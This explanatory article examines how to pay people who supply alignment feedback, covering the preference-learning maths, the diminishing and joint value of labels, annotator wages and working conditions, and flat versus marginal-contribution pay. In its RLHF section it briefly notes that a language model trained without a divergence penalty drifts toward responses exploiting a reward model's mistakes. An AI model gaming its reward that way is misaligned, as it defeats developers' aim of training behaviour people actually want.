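# How to pay people for alignment feedback whose value exists only in combination

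## What alignment feedback is and why its value is joint

Alignment feedback is human judgment that AI developers use to train a model towards behaviour they want. It comes as rankings, ratings, corrections or written principles. A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever its training text contained, including insults and falsehoods, so developers train it further using people's opinions of its answers. A contributor is any person, community or organisation that supplies such feedback, including crowdworkers, hired specialists and chatbot users.

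Deciding how to pay contributors is hard because developers buy judgments in bulk and train on all of them at once, so what any one judgment adds depends on the others in the dataset. The simplest approach is to ignore this and pay for time. Other schemes pay each contributor for the difference their feedback made, or for an average of such differences (the Shapley value). Still others give one sum to a collective body that divides it by its own rules. Knowing what happens to a judgment after someone gives it helps explain why reasonable people disagree about these schemes.

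### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The most common form of alignment feedback is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

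The label records only which answer the person preferred. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, that a pair can be useful even if both answers are wrong. Many interfaces ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. Vendors sell this data in bulk. In Lambert's example of a small contract, a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks for about $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches.

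To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, gives that chance as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of two points gives 88 percent. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages.

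Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, typically a language model refitted so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The reward model can then score responses that no human has read. In the second stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

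average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and τ sets the weight of the penalty on that movement. Without this penalty, the language model tends to drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. The language model that maximises the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ). Solving for r shows that a response's score equals τ × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so this term cancels. The developer can put the log-ratios into the formula and train the language model directly on the pairs.

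Both methods make it hard to decide what to pay for a label. Every label slightly changes the same set of parameters, and nobody can later inspect the model and find the part that a given label produced.

### Why one label is worth almost nothing by itself

In the South African example, the user may have preferred the second answer because it was correct, because it was longer, or because its advice to check a source sounded responsible. A single label is consistent with all three explanations, but other labels can distinguish them. If people elsewhere choose short correct answers over long wrong ones, that rules out length as an explanation, and the first label then provides information about accuracy that it did not provide alone. Many other factors could explain a preference. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from an accompanying course, includes tone, format, taste, the annotator's culture and even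 the interface among those that a reward model reduces to one number.

Labels are also noisy. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time on 300 samples, and presented this as better than the usual range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who relabelled a human-verified set without AI tools matched the original labels in 76 to 81 percent of cases. So roughly one label in five might have been different had someone else given it. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from people wanting different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should preserve these differences in what people want as information about the population. Developers cannot tell from a single label whether it reflects carelessness or a difference in preference.

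Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the performance of reward models changed with the number of labelled comparisons. They used a large reward model to label the data because human annotators would have cost too much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried did hardly better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. The exact threshold may be specific to models of that period, and the researchers noted that some other results at OpenAI, where they worked, contradicted part of the pattern.

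Far beyond the threshold, each further label again adds very little. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With model size held fixed, accuracy rose by 0.015 × log(D), where D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data raises accuracy by about one percentage point. At 80,000 comparisons, one more label raises accuracy by about 0.0000002, or one extra correct prediction in five million, which is too small for any test a developer would run to detect.

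In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the quality of the responses selected with the reward model's help, rather than the reward model itself. They proved, in a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the developer lets the model move far enough from its starting point. Their experiments, which used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to that expression, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would multiply it by only 1.4. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, though, a model supplied the labels, and the result has not yet been tested with human ones.

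A label can therefore be worth little because there are too few others, as with the first thousand, or because there are too many, as with the last hundred thousand.

The second effect is strongest when the new labels repeat what the model learned from the old ones. The statistical reason, given by Liu and colleagues, is that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already assigns to the outcome. At even odds that product is 0.25. Once the model assigns 99 percent probability to the response people will choose, it is about 0.01, a twenty-fifth as much. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one, while one pass over four times as many new comparisons did substantially better. A second person's opinion of the same pair is more useful than a second pass over the first person's because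 it helps average out mistakes, but the benefit of further opinions falls quickly. The method in *DOG-DPO* (2026) selected 11.6 percent of the preference pairs from several safety datasets, and training on those stayed competitive with training on all of them. Much of the material in one dataset duplicated the others, but some had no counterpart elsewhere, and methods that pooled all the pairs before selecting tended to miss it.

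*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared several public datasets and found that the gain from doubling a dataset's size varied a good deal among them. On a broader benchmark, enlarging a dataset sometimes lowered the score.

### When one group's labels make another's more useful

The labels discussed so far mostly compete with each other, but labels from groups with different preferences can complement each other. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on everybody's labels mostly learns the majority's preferences, so it trains that model further on the minority's labels. The minority's feedback builds on what the model has already learned from the majority's, presumably because the two groups agree on a lot (for example, that answers should be grammatical, relevant and not insulting) and the minority's scarce labels don't have to teach that again.

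Personalised reward models show explicitly how the value of one person's labels depends on other people's. In *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025), all users share a small set of underlying scores, which the system learns from everyone's comparisons, and each user has a set of weights recording how much each score matters to them. For a new user, the system learns only the weights, from a few examples. Those examples would teach the model almost nothing if thousands of strangers had not already supplied the shared part. *CoPL* (2025) tests a related approach on 10,000 simulated users, in one version with exactly eight labels each. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and separates the elements that users have in common from those on which they differ, which no one can do using the labels of a single group.

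Contributors' labels also depend on which responses the developer shows them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models. People's preferences varied far more than the models' responses. Averaged over models, a set of four responses sampled in the usual way included one in line with traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. Someone who wants a religious answer to a message about bereavement, but must choose among four secular ones, can label honestly and carefully without revealing that preference. Their feedback may then be worth little because of the responses the developer chose.

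### Coalitions, and an example in dollars

Economists call any subset of the contributors a coalition. The value function v(S) is how much more the model is worth after training on coalition S's feedback alone than before any feedback, so v is zero when there are no contributors. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) set up the problem in much this way in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, treating each preference dataset as one contributor and the unaligned model as the empty coalition. They stress that v depends on the test a developer picks. The same feedback can have a high value for politeness and a low one for accuracy, and its value is undefined without a test.

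In principle, one could measure v by training separate models on separate people's feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) did something similar for demographic groups, fine-tuning models on balanced subsets of the labels and repeating this on seven model architectures. Such experiments yield test scores, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list converting test scores into dollars among the field's unsolved problems.

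Two contributors' pieces of feedback are substitutes if each is worth less once the developer has the other, and complements if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) works out these definitions for information in general and illustrates them with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because either one adds little after the other. Dew point and temperature are complements, because neither alone is much help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. As with v, the classification depends on the decision, so two pieces of information may be substitutes for one purpose and complements for another.

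Suppose three contributors, A, B and C, each supply several thousand preference pairs. A and B come from the same community and give the same information, while C comes from a different community. Suppose also that the developer has assigned a dollar value to every model it could train.

| Whose feedback the developer uses | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | $0 |
| A alone, B alone or C alone | $30 |
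| A and B | $30 |
| A and C, or B and C | $90 |
| A, B and C | $90 |

A and B are perfect substitutes, so once the developer has A's feedback, B's adds nothing. Real people never duplicate each other this exactly, and some of B's labels would help correct A's mistakes, but the extreme case keeps the arithmetic simple. A and C are complements. Their feedback is worth 30 each separately and 90 together, 30 more than the sum. The extra 30 belongs to the combination and can be thought of as the value of knowing which preferences the two communities share, which the developer could not learn from either alone.

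The table of values gives the worth of each coalition, but it doesn't determine how the three should split the 90. Each person's feedback is worth 30 alone. The developer would lose nothing if only A or only B stayed away, but would lose 60 if both did. C's feedback adds 60 when A or B is present, and 30 when neither is. All three can make true claims about their importance. B can say that the developer needs somebody from that community and that B is as good as A. C can say that C is the only one the others can't replace, and A can reply that C's feedback would add only half as much without A or B.

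### How large the pool is, and who gets it

The example assumes that the developer pays out the whole 90 dollars, but it might pay out only 9. Even under a fair formula, each contributor would then get a tenth of what the same formula would give them from 90. The size of the pool is a separate question from how to divide it. The developer would pay at most v, which is 90 here, because above that it would do better to buy no feedback. How far the pool falls below v depends on bargaining power, the substitutes the developer can find, and the law.

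A large pool doesn't guarantee that contributors get paid either. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued 24 major deals for AI training data between 2020 and 2025, some worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Seven of them paid the people who made the material. In the other 17, intermediaries such as publishers and platforms kept the money. For example, Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote. These deals are mostly for text, music and video rather than preference labels. Single labelled examples are rarely sold because checking each one costs too much, so buyers get them in bulk or hire people to produce them.

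### Labour, information or a say

Before deciding how to pay annotators, we need to decide what the payment is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. Coyne writes about designing training pipelines, not about wages, but each role suggests a different thing to pay for.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI described the training of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, as "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team favoured applicants whose labels matched its own, with 75 percent agreement as a soft cut-off. Designers who disagree with such an annotator can overrule them. The annotator sells labour done to someone else's specification, and the natural measure of it is time and care. If A, B and C worked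 equally long and equally well, they have equal claims, and B's claim is no smaller because the developer also hired A to do the same job.

An annotator may instead give the designers information they did not have. This may be a fact that takes expertise to judge, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is safe. It may also be a community's opinion, such as whether a lyric is offensive, which requires a representative sample. If the designers are paying for information, it is worth less to them when it repeats what they already have, so C should arguably earn more than A or B. The argument is weaker when the designers want to learn how opinion varies in a population, because a second person's agreement with the first is also informative.

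Coyne's third role is authority. A representative group of annotators acts as a "mini-legislature", and its verdict gives the designers a reason to act whether or not they think it correct. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a contested election or decline to answer. In this role, contributors have a say in the decision, and it would be strange to price that say by its effect on the result. Jurors receive the same fee whether or not their vote was decisive. B's agreement with A, which made B redundant as a source of information, counts here as a second vote. One could also hold that a say should not be for sale at all, and that any payment is compensation for contributors' time.

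The same annotator may play several roles. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate pipelines because tone of voice, factual accuracy and political controversy call for different roles, and one worker may meet all three in an afternoon. Some mixtures of roles are incoherent, such as treating annotators as representatives of the public while removing those who disagree with the developer's own staff. Coyne calls it misattribution when a company's public account of its annotators' role does not match the pipeline it runs, and warns that this can shift responsibility for a model's harms onto people who had no real control. Pay can also fail to match the stated role, as when a company invites the public to help decide how its model should behave, but pays by the task and discards the answers it did not expect.

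## Flat rates: paying for time or tasks

A flat rate pays a contributor by the hour or by the task, regardless of the feedback's effect on the model. Nearly all hired annotators work on these terms. AI developers usually hire them through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the workers, set their rates and keep the difference between what the developer pays and what the workers get.

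### What the work pays in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates vendors post on their public job boards. On 4 December 2026, the boards listed 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour in mathematics and science, and the same in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave).

Pay for the same kind of work varies widely between platforms. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in the combined law, medicine and finance category, where the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller vendor. The medians within single fields were as follows.

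| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The table covers roles in all countries, so part of each gap reflects where a platform hires. Some individual offers are higher than the table's figures. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys.

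These are advertised rates, and what people earn can be much lower. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the company's average pay at $95 an hour in September 2025, according to Business Insider. That November, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that had employed some 5,000 people at its peak, and then offered contractors places on a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. In the offer email, Mercor justified the cut by promising steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours. Someone who had been working 30 hours a week would need to work more than 39 to earn the same.

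The best evidence on ordinary US workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 of them by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare chatbot answers. Still, the respondents worked for 28 vendors, and the sample would have to be very skewed to give a median of $15 if typical pay were really $95.

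### Hours that nobody pays for

An hourly rate applies only to the hours a vendor counts. In the survey, 66 percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent got any pay for that time. A worker who earns the median wage for the median number of hours, and waits another eight hours unpaid, makes $435 in a 37-hour week, or $11.76 an hour.

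Training and testing take more unpaid time. Fifty-three percent of the respondents said they were not paid for the tests that qualify a worker for a project, and 56 percent of the independent contractors were not paid for training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports similar accounts from people in five countries who work for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary. One, a language specialist in Portugal, estimated that the pay came to roughly the minimum wage.

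Workers also risk having the work stop. A reporter for The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 data workers for an article that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya, a former content marketer, was on a well-paid Mercor project when the company paused it on about her third day and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. A later, almost identical project paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find requests that the model could not handle. Another worker's time limit for such a task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Chris, a television writer, began switching off the software that recorded his hours and finishing tasks unpaid, because he had noticed that colleagues who went over the limit disappeared from the project. Nearly everyone interviewed described demands rising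 while time limits and pay fell.

Workers can also lose access without explanation. In the US survey, 31 percent of workers had been suspended, and most of them got no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag was the only cause.

### An hourly wage and a piece rate

Pay per task, or a piece rate, is also flat, because the amount doesn't depend on what the feedback did for the model. But a piece-rate worker's hourly income depends on how long each task takes, so unclear instructions, slow software and empty queues reduce it, and the worker controls none of these. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, earns 5 to 25 US cents a task across five platforms, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published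 by Dawn. To make $15 an hour, she would have to finish a task every minute without a break at 25 cents each, or every 12 seconds at five cents.

Piece rates can come to very little per hour when all the time people put in is counted. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million small online tasks. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent of workers made more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. These figures are sensitive to how one counts unpaid time, such as hours spent searching for tasks or doing work that the buyer rejects. The average buyer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying buyers posted far more of the work.

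A time limit can turn an hourly wage into a piece rate. A worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task with a five-minute limit pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, anyone who takes twice the allotted time earns $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage.

Piece rates can fall very low when people have few alternatives, as they did in Venezuela. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, draws on interviews with workers on three platforms there. The workers earned $15 to $60 a week, and about $20 on average. This was good money locally, since the paper gives the national minimum wage at the time as about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only when a balance reached $5 to $12, and workers banned before that point lost their balance.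 One platform also required newcomers to take week-long unpaid courses called "boot camps".

Workers lose some of their pay after the platform has sent it. Posada's *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024) traced how Venezuelan workers turn digital dollars into bolivars through e-wallets, cryptocurrency exchanges and local brokers. The intermediaries take commissions, and a cryptocurrency can lose value while a worker holds it. Few workers could afford to quit, because platform work was the main income of three quarters of Venezuelan data workers, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025). *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that some sold selfies for face recognition datasets at $3 to $5 a set, although they worried about what would happen to the pictures.

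From March 2020 to April 2021, Scale AI's platform Remotasks offered workers in Venezuela something closer to a wage, with training, a minimum hourly rate and bonuses. *How do platforms pay data workers?* (Posada, Quijano and Tubaro) analyses the platform's own records of hours, quality and payments for everyone who took part. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and many people made the programme their main source of income. But Remotasks capped the hours it would pay for and applied unclear rules for bonuses and sanctions. Participation fell as conditions worsened in 2021, and Remotasks then closed the programme. The episode shows that a platform can guarantee an hourly rate and still control how much a worker earns, but it can't show what such a rate would do elsewhere, because the programme ran during a pandemic and an economic collapse.

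Miceli and Posada also studied an Argentine outsourcing firm that paid regular salaries for comparable work. In 2019 the salary came to $1.70 an hour, which was the legal minimum in Argentina and very low by US standards. Every worker they interviewed there was still satisfied, mostly because earlier jobs had been worse. The firm's employees had won fixed salaries and benefits by organising.

Kenyan data labellers are organising too. They often earn just a few dollars a day, according to Koebler (2026) in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members when AFP wrote about it in October 2025, wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It has drawn up a code of conduct for the platforms. AFP reported that Remotasks paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours, which the association's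 vice-president likened to "modern slavery". Scale AI replied that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. The two accounts can't both be true of the same workers. Many Kenyans can no longer work for Remotasks, because it shut thousands of African accounts in March 2024, according to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own industry.

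### What preference datasets paid

Researchers who publish preference data often state what they paid. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks them to. Its code of ethics requires them to pay at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, according to the checklist in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

Zhang and colleagues collected one such dataset, Community Alignment, to record how values differ between and within countries. More than 3,600 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own preferences, values and interests. The vendor set hourly rates in advance, from $28 to $90, based on each annotator's country and education.

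For *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers judged the quality of legal work, partly by comparing pairs of documents. Their pay for the same kind of judgment depended on how they were recruited. Those who came through a vendor, Snorkel AI, typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, while those who took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes earned nothing beyond their usual salaries.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that collecting data on cultural values cost about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. Those figures include the vendors' recruitment, management and quality checks, so participants received less. Three annotators for *CommunityBench* (2026) earned about $15 an hour for deciding which of two responses better suited a written profile of a community, while setting their own views aside.

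Researchers who pay badly have a reason not to publish the figure, so these datasets probably overstate typical pay across the market. Some also provide little information about actual earnings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) states only that one of its vendors, Translated, ensures that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. Translated also restricts new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs to reduce the unpaid time they spend looking for work.

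### The case for a fair hourly wage

Flat pay is worth defending when it is a living hourly wage that also covers time spent waiting, training and taking tests. Low piece rates have few of its advantages.

One advantage of flat rates is that the buyer bears the risk. Annotators can't foresee or prevent a failed training run, a dropped product or a discarded dataset. A developer with many projects can offset failures with successes, but an annotator saving for a deposit can't. Suppose a developer cancels a project after collecting a thousand comparisons, which Gao and colleagues found too few to train a reward model much better than chance. Pay by results would be zero because the work hasn't improved any model, whereas an hourly wage would pay for it in full.

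Piece rates often put this risk back on the worker. Workers on one platform that Miceli and Posada studied were told in the instructions that they would not be paid for time spent on sensor recordings that turned out to be faulty. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model misbehave and earning nothing if it didn't, so workers were less likely to be paid for testing a better model. Even an hourly contract leaves some of the risk with workers if the vendor can end it overnight, as Katya found. A notice period or a guaranteed number of hours would move that risk to the buyer too.

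Flat pay also avoids having to measure contributions. In a large dataset, one label's effect is too small to detect, so pay can't be based on it. Hours are easy to count, and workers can check the count themselves, which participants in the Remotasks programme could not do with their bonuses. But tracking hours can become oppressive. Mercor's monitoring software logs people's work to the second and, if they stop typing for a few minutes, prompts them to confirm that they are still working, even though judging a long answer is mostly reading.

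An hourly wage also pays the same for every answer. Community Alignment's annotators earned the same whether they chose a traditional response or a secular one, so they had no financial reason to guess what most people would say. If a developer wants to know what people value, this may be the best argument for flat pay. The argument holds only if workers can't lose the job for giving an unpopular answer. In one task in Miceli and Posada's collection, the instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that anyone giving low-quality responses would be banned without pay. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labelled hateful posts, explained that a buyer might not consider "kick the latinos out" hateful, and would then mark workers wrong if they did. He was paid a flat rate per task, but he still had to guess the buyer's opinion.

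Labour law is easier to apply to wages than to shares in a model's value, because an inspector can compare an hourly wage with a legal minimum. Whether the law applies depends on the worker's status and country. Independent contractors in the United States have no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers in Kenya want changes to three clauses of a bill that they say favours foreign investors.

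It also matters which country's minimum wage applies. A Venezuelan minimum of $1 a month is less than one cent an hour for full-time work, so promising to pay at least that much costs the buyer almost nothing. Under the NeurIPS rule, a US researcher would owe a Venezuelan annotator the US minimum. Three hours at the federal rate come to $21.75, slightly more than the workers in Miceli and Posada's study earned in an average week.

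Flat pay gives equal shares for equal work. In the example of A, B and C, whose combined feedback is worth $90, each gets $30 if the developer pays out the whole value and all three worked the same hours. If B worked twice as long as each of the others, an hourly rate would give B $45 and the others $22.50 each. A rate per label would still give each person $30 if they all produced the same number of labels. In practice the vendor sets the rate first, and the split is still equal if each person gets only $3.

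### Objections and replies

Critics of flat pay say it gives people little reason to be careful. Someone who clicks at random for an hour earns as much as someone who reads every answer twice. Vendors respond with bonuses, dismissal and gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the rest. Defenders of hourly pay can reply that much careless work comes from haste, which piece rates and time limits encourage. More than half of the surveyed US workers who had target times said these were often too short for accurate work. The worker at Mercor whose limit fell to three and a half hours began asking chatbots to write the difficult questions, which the company forbids because it sells human expertise. These accounts come from workers, who have an interest in longer limits, and nobody in them compared the quality of labels under different limits. But they suggest that a buyer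 should try allowing enough time before concluding that hourly pay makes people careless.

Another objection is that a wage gives contributors no share in later gains. Their labels may go on improving models for years, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025 while its contractors were losing $5 an hour. The usual reply is that contributors did not share the losses either, and that someone with rent to pay may reasonably prefer money now to a small stake in an uncertain product. The Kenyan association's demands, as Koebler lists them, are for better pay and conditions, not a share in revenue, though that may only reflect what its members think they can get. The reply is also much weaker when the wage is $2 an hour, because workers who give up all future gains should get a decent guaranteed sum in return, and whether they do depends on their bargaining strength. Contributors can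 also receive both, as they do at Karya, an Indian data organisation that pays royalties on top of wages.

The objection most specific to alignment feedback is that flat rates pay the same for redundant and rare knowledge. B's feedback adds nothing once the developer has A's, while C's adds $60, yet each gets $30. A and C could get $45 each by selling their feedback together without B, since it would still be worth $90. A defender can answer that B did the work in good faith and that the redundancy is the developer's fault for hiring two people from the same community. Developers can correct this by recruiting differently, without cutting anyone's pay. B's feedback also isn't redundant in the role that Coyne calls authority.

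Flat rates vary with local wages and the scarcity of qualifications. Community Alignment's vendor set pay by education and country, so a person with a rare outlook and no degree could earn less than a graduate whose opinions were already common in the dataset. An hour of answers about cultural values cost about half as much in China as in Singapore, though nothing suggests the Chinese answers were half as informative. To pay C for what C's labels add, a developer would have to find out how much worse the model would be without them.

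## Pay by marginal contribution

Standard economic theory holds that in a competitive labour market a worker's wage equals what the employer would lose if the worker left. An employer offering less would lose the worker to a rival, and one offering more would save money by letting the worker go. Supporters of pay by marginal contribution want the same rule for feedback. Each contributor would get the value the model would lose without their labels, however many hours the labels took.

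### Data as labour

The proposal grew out of a campaign to make internet companies pay users for their data. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) built on a 2013 book by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, one of its co-authors. It argued that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's browsing that belongs to whoever collects it, and that society should treat it as labour instead. It compared this change to the end of slavery and feudalism, when reformers won workers their marginal product. It also argued that failing to pay for data makes the data worse, because companies that don't pay the people who know most about a task end up getting labels from people who know little about it.

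They expected marginal value to be easier to measure in AI than in most industries, because companies record how their algorithms perform on different datasets. They were already designing payments for data workers at Microsoft based on marginal value. In a 2023 talk, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, Lanier extended the idea to large models. He wanted to explain their outputs by the relative influence of particular people's data.

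The comparison with wages depends on competition between buyers, which the group thought was missing. Their companion article for Brookings, *Should we treat data as labor?*, describes the big platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so few rivals that they can keep the price low and buy less. They cited experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which a 10 percent rise in pay attracted much less than 10 percent more work. Under the textbook formula for a single buyer, that implies a wage below half of marginal product. So they used marginal contribution as the standard for what data workers should get, and looked to competition, unions and regulation to achieve it.

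Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, explains that many people find it odd to call browsing labor because it takes little effort and doesn't feel like work. But users have the same weak bargaining position with platforms that workers have with employers, and Jonker thinks this justifies similar protections, such as data unions and data strikes. Hired annotators are obviously working, but that doesn't settle how to price their labels, since plenty of work earns a flat wage.

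### The leave-one-out formula

If N is the set of everyone who contributed, the rule is

pay to contributor i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This is leave-one-out pay. In the running example, A and B supply the same information and C supplies something different. The formula gives these results for three sets of contributors.

| Who contributes | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total pay | Value of the model |
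|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $0 | $0 | $60 | $60 | $90 |
| A and C | $60 | – | $60 | $120 | $90 |
| A and B | $0 | $0 | – | $0 | $30 |

With all three present, A and B get nothing because either can replace the other, and $30 of the $90 goes unpaid. With only A and C present, losing either would reduce the model's value by $60, so the developer owes them $60 each, or $120 for a model worth $90.

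If contributors join one at a time and each receives the amount by which the total rises, the payments always add up to v(N). Leave-one-out instead pays every contributor as if they were the last to join. This underpays substitutes, who add least when they come last, and overpays complements, who add most. For example, it counts the $30 that A and C create together twice, once for each of them. The payments match the pool only if contributions neither overlap nor reinforce each other, or if the two errors happen to cancel. Similarly, in wage theory, marginal products add up to total output when doubling every input exactly doubles the output.

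Large preference datasets can miss this condition by a wide margin. In Bai and colleagues' formula, accuracy grows as 0.015 × log(D), again with a natural logarithm. If the labels are interchangeable and a model's value is proportional to its accuracy, the last label adds 0.015/D. Paying that much for every label distributes 0.015 in total, or 1.5 percentage points' worth of accuracy, whether there are 8,000 labels or 80,000. But going from 2,000 labels to 80,000 raises accuracy by about 5.5 points. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues were more hopeful about returns to data, because they expected larger datasets to open up harder and more valuable tasks. If returns did increase in that way, the developer would owe more than the model was worth.

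A developer could scale the payments to fit the pool, but the results are strange. If only A and C contribute, each gets $45. If B then joins and adds nothing new, A's pay falls to zero and C's doubles to $90, even though C's labels alone are worth only $30.

Without scaling, B's arrival cuts the developer's bill from $120 to $60 and leaves the model just as good, so the developer would profit from recruiting people whose labels it doesn't need. Yet A did the same work in both cases, and A and B together are worth $60 to the developer, which they could demand by jointly withholding their labels. A defender can still say that competition normally works this way, since a second bakery lowers the price of bread even if the first could have fed the whole town.

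### Estimating the loss without retraining

To compute leave-one-out pay exactly, a developer has to train the model once with everybody's labels and then once for each contributor, leaving out that person's labels. Community Alignment has more than 3,600 annotators, so this would take more than 3,600 training runs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a label without retraining the model. The developer gives every label a weight of 1, calculates how quickly the model's test score would change if one label's weight fell slightly, and assumes that the score would keep changing at that rate until the weight reached zero.

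Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to preference labels. They measured a reward model by its loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, where a higher loss means worse predictions. The influence of label i on that loss is

− (gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of label i's loss)

A gradient lists, for each model parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The label's gradient shows which way the label pushes the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how strongly the whole training set resists changes to them, so multiplying by its inverse shows how far they would move. The test gradient then shows how that movement changes the test loss, and a positive result means the label makes the reward model worse.

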